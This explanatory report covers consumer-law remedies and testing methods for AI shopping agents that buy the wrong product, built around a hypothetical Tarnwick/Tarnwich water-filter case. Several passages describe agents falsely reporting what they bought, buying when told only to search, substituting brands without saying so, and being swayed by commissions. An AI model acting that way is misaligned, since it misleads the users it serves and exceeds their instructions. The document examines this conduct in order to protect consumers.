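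Under the general law of mistake, whether the user can cancel depends largely on what the shop did. A party can usually cancel over its own serious mistake if the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless the mistaken party had accepted the risk. A shop that typed "Tarnwick" into the brand field of a Tarnwich listing caused the agent's mistake, so the user should be able to cancel. If the listing was accurate and the agent misread one letter, the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake, and the user probably can't cancel.

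Sales law divides the cases in much the same way. In both the United States and Britain, a buyer can normally reject goods that don't match the seller's description. A Tarnwich filter sold as "Tarnwick" doesn't match, but one sold as "Tarnwich" does, even if the user wanted a Tarnwick.

### British law on misleading practices

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits unfair commercial practices and defines them broadly enough to include how a provider designs and runs its agent, according to CMS. An agent that offers to buy a named product at a stated price must give certain information, such as the product's main characteristics, the seller's identity and any right to cancel. If the agent omits any of this information, the provider may break the law even if nobody suffers a loss.

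A provider may also break the law if its agent invents a detail, misreads a listing or misunderstands the instruction, but only if the error leads the average consumer to make a decision about the purchase that they would not otherwise have made. Approving a filter because the agent wrongly called it Tarnwick is such a decision. This requirement is a problem when the agent buys without approval, because the user decided to delegate before the error occurred. The user might instead point to a later decision, such as keeping the parcel because the agent falsely reported that the Tarnwick filters had arrived. Consumer law counts keeping a product as a decision about it.

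The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator that enforces these rules, published guidance in March 2026. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company built it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and a business may also have to compensate customers. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

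The guidance mostly concerns businesses that use AI to market products, answer customers or process refunds. Its closest example to a shopping agent is a service that searches for the cheapest deals. The results should match the customer's criteria, and the business should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. An agent provider that kept returning Tarnwich to people who had asked for Tarnwick would fail to match their criteria. But the CMA doesn't discuss agents that complete the purchase, so it's unclear how much a user must see before the agent spends the money.

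Other British rules require the shop to show key information directly before an order and to make the buyer acknowledge the obligation to pay, usually with a button such as "Buy now". But the shop doesn't control the agent's screen. CMS suggests that an agent provider could itself be engaging in an unfair practice if its design prevents shops from complying. It also thinks regulators might accept a shop giving the information only to the agent when the agent acts for the user.

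### Fourteen days to change your mind

European buyers often don't need to prove that anyone made a mistake. Someone who buys online from a business can generally cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, as BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Britain has kept the same right. For goods, the period normally runs from delivery, and the buyer may have to pay for the return. Exceptions include perishable food, custom-made goods and sealed products that are unsuitable for return for hygiene reasons once opened. A shop might argue that the last exception covers an opened water filter, but in *slewo v Ledowski* (2019) the European Court of Justice held that it didn't cover a mattress whose buyer had removed the protective film.

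The right to cancel is the most useful protection for a user whose agent misread a name, because it applies no matter who was at fault. But the user has to notice the mistake within the 14 days, and a user who trusts an order history that lists "Tarnwick" may not read the box until after that.

EU law also requires online shops to have buyers explicitly acknowledge that an order creates an obligation to pay. Otherwise, the contract doesn't bind the buyer. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), written by the law professor Christoph Busch for the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds it unresolved whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for the user. If it can't, users could refuse to pay even when the agent bought exactly what they wanted, and shops would have good reason to block agents. Busch adds that existing rules give little guidance on how to divide the loss between the consumer,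 the agent provider and the shop. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the paper's series.

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements. The Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

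*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) notes that the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act covers AI agents that act on people's behalf. It is less clear how well the act would protect the people who use them, a question that *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves for later study. One article would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A page that tricks only an agent does not deceive a consumer, but a regulator could argue that it distorts the user's behaviour, since the user ends up buying something else.

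The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers personal injury and damage to a consumer's property, so it might help the buyer if the wrong filter cracked the jug, but it does not cover the price of an unwanted filter.

### Federal and state law in the United States

American buyers have no general right to cancel an online purchase. The Federal Trade Commission's three-day cooling-off rule covers sales at the buyer's home or at temporary locations such as hotel rooms, so the Tarnwick user depends mainly on the shop's returns policy.

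The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, which could include an agent's false claim to have bought Tarnwick. Only the Commission can enforce that ban, but many states let consumers sue under similar laws. Some states also don't let companies defend themselves by blaming the AI. Utah has applied such a rule to its consumer protection laws since 2024. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The user still has to prove that the provider broke some other rule.

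Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the bill would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also have a federal standards body identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) described a qualifying agent provider as the user's "authorized representative" in dealings with large platforms. That status could make it harder for users to disown an agent's order, but would also give them a clearer basis for holding the provider to their instructions. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

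### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case of a company being held responsible for its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to a page it linked to, the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

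The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88, the difference between the fare Moffatt had paid and the discounted one, plus interest and fees.

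The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada was describing its own policy on its own site. The closest equivalent is a shop whose own agent says it ordered Tarnwick when it ordered Tarnwich. An independent agent provider could argue that the shop's listing was the authoritative source and that the user could have read it. That argument is weak when the agent made the purchase on its own, since the user delegated the purchase to avoid reading listings.

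### Card disputes

A user who can't get a refund from the shop may ask the bank to reverse the payment. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the user authorised. In the United States, the user's rights also depend on the kind of card.

Credit cards offer more protection against wrong goods. Federal law lets cardholders dispute a charge for goods not delivered as agreed, including goods different from those ordered. This helps if the shop accepted an order for Tarnwick and sent Tarnwich, but not if the agent ordered Tarnwich, because the shop then delivered what it had agreed to. Cardholders can also raise some claims against the shop with the card issuer, but normally only for purchases above $50, so an $18 filter doesn't qualify. Britain's equivalent applies to goods priced above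 £100.

Debit cards come under Regulation E, which protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers but has no general remedy for wrong goods. A transfer is unauthorised if another person starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The official commentary makes an exception when a consumer gives a card or login to someone who then exceeds the consumer's instructions. The consumer bears the full loss until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

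The commentary's examples are a family member and a co-worker, so it was plainly written with human helpers in mind. If the rule extends to an agent provider, the user has handed over access and must bear the loss. If a court instead treats the agent as the user's tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in Amazon's case against Perplexity, the user made the payment and again bears the loss. It is even harder to call the payment unauthorised where the user approved the order with a fingerprint, as in ChatGPT Wallet.

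### What a signed record proves

Fortune's article describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task the user set.

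Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, addresses this with "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what each party agreed to. Suppose the user asks for Tarnwick filters for up to $35 and then goes to work. Under the first public version of AP2, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent writes an intent mandate, with a description such as "Tarnwick water filters", the spending limit and an expiry time. The user approves and signs it on a phone. The signature is good evidence that somebody with access to the user's phone approved this text and that nobody has changed it since.
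2. The shop signs a cart containing one Tarnwich filter at $18. This proves what the shop offered and at what price.
3. The agent checks the cart against the intent mandate and accepts it. If the user had been present, the user would have signed the cart as well, which would prove that they approved its contents but not that they noticed the spelling.
4. The bank receives a payment mandate, which shows that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

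Every signature in this chain can be valid even if the user receives the wrong filter. Ordinary software can check that the price was below the limit and that the order arrived before the deadline, but somebody has to decide whether "Tarnwick water filters" meant only that brand. A signature proves that the user approved the words, but not what the user meant by them. The agent also wrote the description, so the user may have approved a paraphrase that had already dropped the word "only".

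AP2 partly solves this. The intent mandate can list specific product codes, and a list containing only the Tarnwick filter's code would rule out Tarnwich. But in the first version the list was optional, and an empty one allowed any product. A user might leave it empty because they don't care about the brand or because they have never heard of product codes.

In Fortune, Aashis Luitel proposes that the agent provider turn each request into limits that other systems can enforce, and ask the user to approve them before the agent starts. For the brand, the provider could ask "Tarnwick only, or any filter that fits?" and store the answer as a separate field. The law firm FBT Gibbons likewise recommends that companies record authority to substitute separately from authority to search or pay. A shop or bank could then reject the Tarnwich cart automatically, and the user would have evidence that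 the agent had disobeyed.

Without it, signed records may help shops and banks more than users, because they easily prove that the user approved a cart marked "Tarnwich" and make it hard to show that the user misread the name.

### What agent providers disclaim

If the shop and the bank have both done what they agreed to do, the buyer can only turn to the agent provider. In its general terms for American users in 2025, before it launched ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI offered the service "as is". It warned that output might be inaccurate and made users responsible for checking it before relying on it. It limited its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Most disputes had to go to arbitration, although small-claims court was also an option.

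Google's general terms for American users similarly disclaimed implied warranties as far as the law allowed and limited liability to $200 or 12 months' fees. Amazon disclaimed responsibility for other businesses' offerings, and when it launched Buy for Me, it sent customers to the brand's own shop for returns.

The limits would not matter for an $18 filter, but they would for a free user whose agent bought the wrong $900 laptop. For small purchases, the user's duty to check the output is a greater obstacle. That duty makes sense when an agent recommends products, but it is much harder to justify when the agent buys while the user is at work, because the user can check only after the money is spent.

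British users are in a stronger position. CMS explains that a blanket exclusion of liability would be unfair and unenforceable under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, and that narrower limits must generally be fair and transparent. Providers could therefore face damages claims from consumers, but few people would sue over a purchase as small as a water filter. For losses of that size, a refund promise from the provider would help most users more than a right to sue.

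The table shows where the Tarnwick user should start. In most cases that is the shop, even when the agent was at fault, because the shop has the money and can take the filters back.

| Cause of the error | First party to claim against | Likely remedy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller listed Tarnwich as "Tarnwick" | Seller | Refund because the goods don't match the description, or a credit card dispute | If only the agent read the false entry, the user needs the provider's records to prove it |
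| The shop accepted an order for Tarnwick and sent Tarnwich | Shop | The right filter or a refund, or a credit card dispute | Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right |
| The agent misread an accurate listing | Shop, then agent provider | Cancellation within 14 days in the EU and Britain; the shop's returns policy in the US | No general US right to return the filter, and the provider's terms limit its liability |
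| The agent bought Tarnwich as a substitute and didn't say so | Shop for a return, then agent provider | Refund, and possibly a claim that the provider misled the user | The record may not show whether "Tarnwick" meant that brand only |
| The user approved a screen that said "Tarnwich" | Shop | Return or cancellation | The signed approval is evidence against the user |
| The user asked the agent only to search, and it bought | Shop for a return, then agent provider | Refund, and possibly damages from the provider | The bank may see a valid payment and treat it as authorised |

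## How an agent's fidelity can be tested

An agent's fidelity is how closely its purchase and its report of that purchase match what the user asked for. Measuring it requires giving the agent the same task many times and comparing the results with the instruction, because neither the user nor Tarnwick's maker can tell from one wrong parcel whether the agent makes that mistake once in ten orders or once in ten thousand.

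### The ACES shop

ACES is a mock online shop that researchers at Columbia, Yale and a company called MyCustomAI built for the paper *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. A search brings up eight products in two rows of four, all taken from real Amazon listings. The agent sees a screenshot and picks one product. It can't open product pages, so the shop tests only the choice from these results. The experiments covered eight kinds of goods, from toothpaste to washing machines.

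The researchers ran the main experiments in August 2025 and repeated some in September. They focused on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The percentages apply only to those models, but the method still works.

In one test, researchers told agents to choose an Otterbox phone case or Colgate toothpaste, with 50 runs for each. None of the seven models chose another brand. This is reassuring about plain instructions, but the task was easy because only one listing matched the request. A perfect score in about 100 runs is also compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%. Colour instructions caused slightly more errors, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 3.8% of the time when told to pick the pink product.

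Another test used eight listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or slightly better rated. With a 1% discount, GPT-4o missed the cheapest listing in 25.8% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 9.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. With an extra 0.1 stars, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the best-rated listing in 28.7% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always found it.

Few buyers would care about a 1% discount, but the agents' explanations are more worrying. Some hadn't noticed the difference, and others dismissed it as a display error or a pricing mistake. An agent that reasons this way about a price could also dismiss the last letter of "Tarnwich" as a typing error.

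### What influenced the agents' choices

In the main experiment, the user asked only for a good product of a certain kind. The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each kind of product, shuffling the listings and randomly changing the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also added labels to some listings, such as "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or a warning that few were left. Because the changes were random, the researchers could separate the effect of each one from the appeal of the product itself.

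They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for studying choices from a fixed set of options. It gives each listing a score:

U = position + labels + β₁ ln(price) + β₂(rating) + β₃ ln(reviews) + θ + ε

Each position and label raises or lowers a listing's score by a fixed amount. The β values measure how strongly the agent responds to price, rating and reviews. θ covers anything else that makes the product attractive, and ε is random variation. If V is the score without ε, the probability that the agent picks a listing is e^V for that listing divided by the sum of e^V for all eight listings.

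Adding an amount b to a listing's score multiplies its odds by e^b. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.89. A listing with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. The label raises them to 2.89 to 9, a chance of 24.3%. The table shows the new chance after several changes, each starting from 10%. The last two rows are calculated from the study's published coefficients.

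| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Price 40% lower | 20.3% | 20.2% | 25.4% |

The 40% cut matches Tarnwich's discount. With two of the three models, moving a filter up one row would have helped it more than that discount. The small penalty for the "Sponsored" label therefore gives little protection against paid influence, because sellers often pay for a better position, which can help them more than the label hurts them.

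The models also preferred different columns, with GPT-4.1 favouring the first, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly change this bias in Claude or GPT-4.1. When told that the user was price-sensitive, all three models gave price more than three times as much weight, and the "Overall Pick" label lost almost all its influence over Claude and GPT-4.1. A platform's recommendation seems to influence an agent less when the agent has been told what its user wants.

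A repeat of the experiment used a plain list of product data instead of a screenshot. The "Overall Pick" label had an even stronger effect, raising a 10% chance of being chosen to between 56% and 73%. A test that uses screenshots therefore can't show how the same model will behave when it reads a product feed.

### Rewritten listings and updated models

Sellers can adapt their listings to agents. For each kind of product, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's title using only its real features, then compared 200 runs before and after the change. The product's share of purchases rose an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the shopping agent, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of individual results showed no significant change, but some gains were large. One mousepad's share rose 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the agent after the new title moved its non-slip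 and waterproof features nearer the front.

A model update can change purchases even when the listings stay the same. During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version. The office lamp and toilet paper that the model chose most often changed, and its slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top. That preference then nearly doubled between August and late September, although the model's name stayed the same.

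The researchers later tested newer models, and a poster for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. According to Agile Brand Guide's *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, the latest models in December 2025 almost never failed the simple price and rating tests, but they still chose different products. A Fitbit watch's share rose from about 45% to 77% between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 25% to 6% between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. These figures are second-hand, and the site's description of the stapler results doesn't match the October 2025 version of the study. If they are roughly right, better models make fewer obvious mistakes, but their choices are still unpredictable when no product is clearly best.

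Other researchers have built similar tests. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* varies prices, ratings and psychological nudges on realistic shopping pages, and also finds strong biases. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* gives 29 models each choice twice, reordering the options the second time so that a preference for one position cancels out. Foody, Nitski and Vidgen (2025), in a benchmark published through the company Mercor, test broader consumer tasks, including shopping. The best model in December 2025, GPT-5.1, scored 56.1%.

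A low score on a broad benchmark doesn't show whether similar brand names caused any of the failures. Trademark lawyers already have a way to isolate the effect of a name.

### How trademark surveys measure confusion

Suppose researchers show shoppers a box of Tarnwich filters and 20% say Tarnwick makes them. Some of those shoppers may be guessing, and others may name Tarnwick because it is the only filter brand they know. They might give the same answer about any filter, so the 20% overstates the confusion that the Tarnwich name causes.

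Survey experts correct for this with a control group. The test group sees the disputed product, and the control group sees one that is as similar as possible but has a harmless name. If 8% of the control group also say Tarnwick, the experts subtract that from the test group's 20% and attribute the remaining 12 points to the disputed name.

The choice of control can decide the result. If the control group sees a toaster, hardly anyone will say Tarnwick, and the survey will exaggerate the confusion. If it sees a filter called "Tarnwitch", the control name may cause as much confusion as the disputed one, and the difference between the groups will almost disappear.

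American lawyers commonly use two kinds of survey, each named after a case. In *Union Carbide v. Ever-Ready* (1976), respondents saw the defendant's product and answered open questions about who made it and what else that company sold. Hardly anyone named Union Carbide, but more than half named products it sold, such as Eveready batteries. The court counted this as confusion because buyers don't need to know the name of the company behind a trademark. An Eveready survey works best for famous brands, since respondents have to think of the brand themselves.

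In *SquirtCo v. Seven-Up* (1980), survey respondents heard advertisements for Squirt and a rival drink called Quirst, then said whether they thought the same company made both. This method also works for lesser-known brands, but critics argue that it can suggest a connection people would not otherwise have made. A test of a shopping agent is closer to this method, because the instruction gives the agent the name "Tarnwick" before it sees Tarnwich.

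### A controlled test for agents

The following test is an original proposal, and all its figures are invented.

1. Build a mock shop with eight water filters, including Tarnwick at $30. In the test version, one of the others is Tarnwich at $18. In the control version, that filter is called Belmora, and everything else about it stays the same.
2. Tell the agent to buy Tarnwick filters. Run each version 200 times, varying the order of the listings and the wording of the request in the same way for both.
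3. Count the runs in which the agent buys Tarnwich in the test version or Belmora in the control version.
4. Subtract the control rate from the test rate.

Suppose the agent buys Tarnwich in 34 of the 200 test runs (17%) and Belmora in 6 of the 200 control runs (3%). The agent may have bought Belmora because it was cheap or near the top of the page, but those reasons apply equally to Tarnwich. The difference of 14 percentage points is therefore evidence that the similar name causes wrong purchases.

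The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is approximately:

1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83/200 + 0.03 × 0.97/200) ≈ 0.057

The margin is about 6 points either way, so the effect is probably between 8 and 20 points. The formula treats the two sets of runs as independent, but using the same page orders and requests in both versions will usually make the true margin somewhat smaller.

A confidence interval from 200 runs of a shopping agent means less than one from a survey of 200 shoppers, because the runs may all come from one version of one model. If that model always gave the same answer to the same page, showing it the page 200 times would provide no more information than showing it once. Varying the page reveals more about that model, but not about how other agents behave.

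To estimate the effect across the market, testers would have to include the agents people use and weight each agent's result by its share of purchases. If an agent with 60% of purchases showed the 14-point effect and one with the other 40% showed a 1-point effect, the weighted average would be 8.8 points. A trademark owner who tested only the first agent would report 14.

The test measures agents' mistakes, not human confusion. To measure confusion, researchers could show people the messages the agent wrote after the wrong purchases, along with messages from a control group, and ask who made the filters.

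### Four further measures

The controlled test isolates the effect of one name. Four other measures would show more about how well an agent serves its user:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Brand-match rate | Share of requests for an in-stock brand that end with a purchase of that brand | Wrong sizes, counterfeits and needlessly expensive sellers |
| Undisclosed-substitution rate | Share of requests for a named brand in which the agent buys another brand without saying so | Substitutions that the agent discloses but the user doesn't want |
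| Commission effect | Share of runs in which the agent picks a product when it pays a commission, minus the share when it doesn't | Bias that has nothing to do with the commission |
| Value lost | Value to the user of the best available option, minus the value of what the agent bought | Anything the user cares about that the tester doesn't know |

#### Brand-match rate

If the agent in the invented test bought Tarnwick in all the other runs, its brand-match rate would be 83% with Tarnwich in the shop and 97% with Belmora. A published rate therefore means little unless the tester also describes the competing products. Testers should report abandoned orders separately, because leaving them out would let an agent improve its score by giving up on difficult purchases, while counting them as ordinary errors would penalise an agent for sensibly stopping to ask the user.

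#### Undisclosed-substitution rate

The rate of undisclosed substitutions is most useful when the requested brand is out of stock. Suppose one agent receives 200 requests for Tarnwick, buys another brand in 80 cases and fails to mention the change in 20 of them. Its rate is 10% of requests, or 25% of substitutions. A second agent also receives 200 requests and substitutes only 10 times, but fails to mention it in 5, so its rate is 2.5% of requests, or 50% of substitutions. The share of requests shows how often users will encounter an undisclosed substitution, and the share of substitutions shows how far they can trust the agent to report one.

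Neither figure shows whether the agent deliberately stayed silent or mistook the brand and so had no reason to report anything. Testers would have to examine the agent's logs to find out, and even those may not show which happened.

#### Commission effect

If the agent picks Tarnwich in 30% of runs without a commission and 45% with one, the commission's effect is 15 percentage points. Models in the sponsored-flight experiments often followed the company's instructions regardless of the commission, so a thorough test would also compare runs with and without those instructions. It would also check the agent's questions to the user for bias.

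Only the agent provider can easily run this test on a commercial product. An outside tester can build an agent from the same model and add an invented commission, but that agent may not have the same instructions or payment arrangements as the commercial one.

#### Value lost

Suppose a user would pay up to $34 for a Tarnwick filter and $20 for a Tarnwich one. Buying Tarnwick for $30 leaves the user $4 better off, while buying Tarnwich for $18 leaves them only $2 better off. An agent that buys Tarnwich therefore costs this user $2.

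Another user also asks for Tarnwick but would value either filter at $34. Tarnwich would be worth $16 more to this user than its price, so an agent that follows the instruction leaves them $12 worse off than if it had bought Tarnwich. That agent scores perfectly on brand match and poorly on value. Neither measure directly rewards an agent for mentioning the cheaper filter and letting the user decide.

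Real users rarely state such exact values, so testers usually have to invent them. Li used invented shoppers to test biased questions, and cautions that an agent's choice of product doesn't show how much a real person benefits from it. An average can also hide rare but serious losses.

Combining the four measures into a single score would hide these conflicts. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* recommends public dashboards instead of a ranking, to show how strongly each agent responds to factors such as price, position and labels. Separate scores would suit fidelity too, because an agent that always buys the right brand may still be poor at disclosing substitutions.

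### Can AI replace human survey respondents?

Surveys of people are slow and expensive, so trademark owners may be tempted to ask AI models to play the shoppers. The answers in these artificial surveys are supposed to predict what people would believe, whereas a test of a shopping agent examines the model's own behaviour.

*Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* (2026), which the consultancy FTI prepared for the International Trademark Association (INTA), considers a related use of AI, helping trademark offices decide whether a new mark is too close to an existing one under the 13 factors that the US office applies. INTA knew of no office with a fully integrated AI system for this work. It expects AI to make examination faster and more consistent, but regards the process as "deeply human-centric" and wants examiners to keep responsibility for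 the legal judgement. The case for using people is even stronger in a survey, because their perceptions are the evidence.

The best evidence for artificial respondents comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from *Just Ask for a Table*. Researchers at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive compared answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 9,300 human responses to 57 surveys about personal care products. People had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each product. The researchers gave each model a product description and a person's characteristics, such as age and income, and asked it to answer as that person.

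When the models were asked for a number, they usually chose 3, whereas most people chose 4 or 5. The researchers got better results by asking for a written answer. They used embeddings to compare it with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and converted the similarities into a rating. With this method, GPT-4o's average ratings tracked the human averages about 90% as closely as one half of the human respondents tracked the other half. The spread of its ratings also became much more realistic.

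Another of the study's results is a reason for caution in trademark surveys. When the researchers left out the personal characteristics, Gemini's overall spread of ratings matched the human one even more closely, but its ability to distinguish popular products from unpopular ones fell from 92% of the achievable correlation to 50%. Artificial respondents can therefore produce realistic totals while responding too little to the particular product. In a trademark case, a believable confusion rate of 15% would be worthless if the model gave much the same answers whatever the product was called.

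Purchase intentions also differ from confusion. A model can learn what people like from reviews and other writing, but confusion often depends on a quick glance or an imperfect memory. A model asked about Tarnwich can read every letter and may recognise the question as a trademark survey. The study's corporate authors have an interest in cheaper consumer research, although that doesn't invalidate the comparison with human data.

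Evidence from simulated shopping is less encouraging. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared people with AI agents that played customers using Amazon's Rufus assistant. The agents completed the tasks but chose different products than the people did. When they were free to buy nothing, they still added a product to the cart in 76 of 80 sessions. They also described the experience in more uniformly positive language than the people did.

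Artificial respondents could still help researchers find unclear questions or compare possible control names before paying for a survey. But surveys about human confusion need human respondents until someone shows that artificial ones can predict the results of many real trademark surveys they have not seen, including the difference between the test and control groups.

### Who should run the tests

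Agent providers have the best data, including data on any commissions, and they can test a new version before releasing it. But they have a reason to choose easy tests and keep bad results private. Trademark owners have the opposite incentive and may look for the agent that makes the most mistakes.

Consumer organisations are better placed to run public tests, since they already buy products anonymously and compare them. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit known for product testing, plans to test benchmarks that measure AI agents' duty of loyalty. It works with Stanford on a project that aims to build agents that act in the consumer's interest, described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) sets out a legal framework and a dataset that the project commissioned for testing loyalty. Greenwood's earlier workshop report, *Defining ‘Loyalty’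 for AI Agents*, describes a call for consumer organisations to develop standard tests of what agents are claimed to do.

These groups haven't settled what a loyal agent must do or who should certify it. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a discussion in which some participants wanted three levels of loyalty and others wanted a simple pass or fail. The possible certifiers included Consumer Reports itself, a new professional association and a scheme modelled on B Corp, which certifies companies for their social and environmental standards. Shoppers would understand a pass-or-fail result more easily, but someone would have to decide how many substitutions an agent could make without telling the shopper and still pass.

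Testers also have to decide who will grade the results. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* mentions using AI models as judges. Ordinary software can calculate the brand-match rate by comparing product codes, without an AI judge. An AI judge may be useful for checking whether an agent disclosed a substitution, but people should check a sample of its grades, because two AI judges in the airline experiments graded the same answers very differently.

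Consumer organisations could reasonably run the shopping tests, while independent auditors check the providers' commissions and internal instructions. The testers should keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly, so that providers can't train their agents to pass a known test. They should use both real and invented brands. Invented names prevent a model from relying on what it learned in training, but they can't reveal whether it tends to replace an unfamiliar name with a famous one.

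### How often to test

Providers should test every new model and every significant change to the agent's instructions or search tools. Outside testers should also repeat a smaller set of tasks each month, because an agent's behaviour can change without an announcement, as Gemini's did in 2025.

Detecting a small change in the rate of a rare error takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the rate of wrong purchases from 3% to 6%, a tester would need roughly 750 runs of each version. That is practical in a mock shop but expensive with real purchases. Testers could run regular checks in the mock shop and make a smaller number of real purchases to find problems it doesn't reproduce, such as false product data or an unexpected item in the parcel.

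### Test results in court

A trademark owner could present an agent test through an expert witness. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an American judge would ask whether the expert used a reliable method and applied it properly. English courts are more cautious about surveys. In 2012, at an earlier stage of the *Interflora* case, the Court of Appeal held that judges should admit a survey only if its likely value justifies its cost. An English judge might apply similar caution to an agent test.

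The 14-point result would be good evidence that the Tarnwich name makes one agent buy the wrong filters, but a court that didn't count agents' mistakes as confusion would still need evidence of what people believed.

The result might be more useful against the agent provider. If Tarnwick's maker sent the provider the result and the logs, the provider could no longer say it was unaware of the problem. A court that ordered the provider to fix the agent could require another test to check that the fix worked. A buyer could also use the result to challenge an advertisement claiming that the agent always buys the requested brand.

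The court would need to know which version of the agent the expert tested. A test of today's agent is weak evidence about purchases made two years ago if the provider has since replaced the model. The expert should keep the model's version number, the instructions, the product pages and a complete record of every run. ACES already saves each run in files that others can inspect, so the opposing side could look for errors.

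The opposing side should also receive the results of unsuccessful tests. Agent runs cost little, so an owner could try dozens of shop designs and show the court only the one that produced the most mistakes. At the usual 95% confidence level, about one test in twenty will appear to show an effect even if the name has none. Experts could avoid this problem by recording the design and the number of runs before they start.

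An expert can't repeat a test on a model that is no longer available. Google withdrew the Gemini preview while the ACES researchers were still writing their paper, and a trademark case can last much longer than writing a paper does. Once the model has been withdrawn, the best remaining evidence may be records of real purchases, most of which the agent provider holds.
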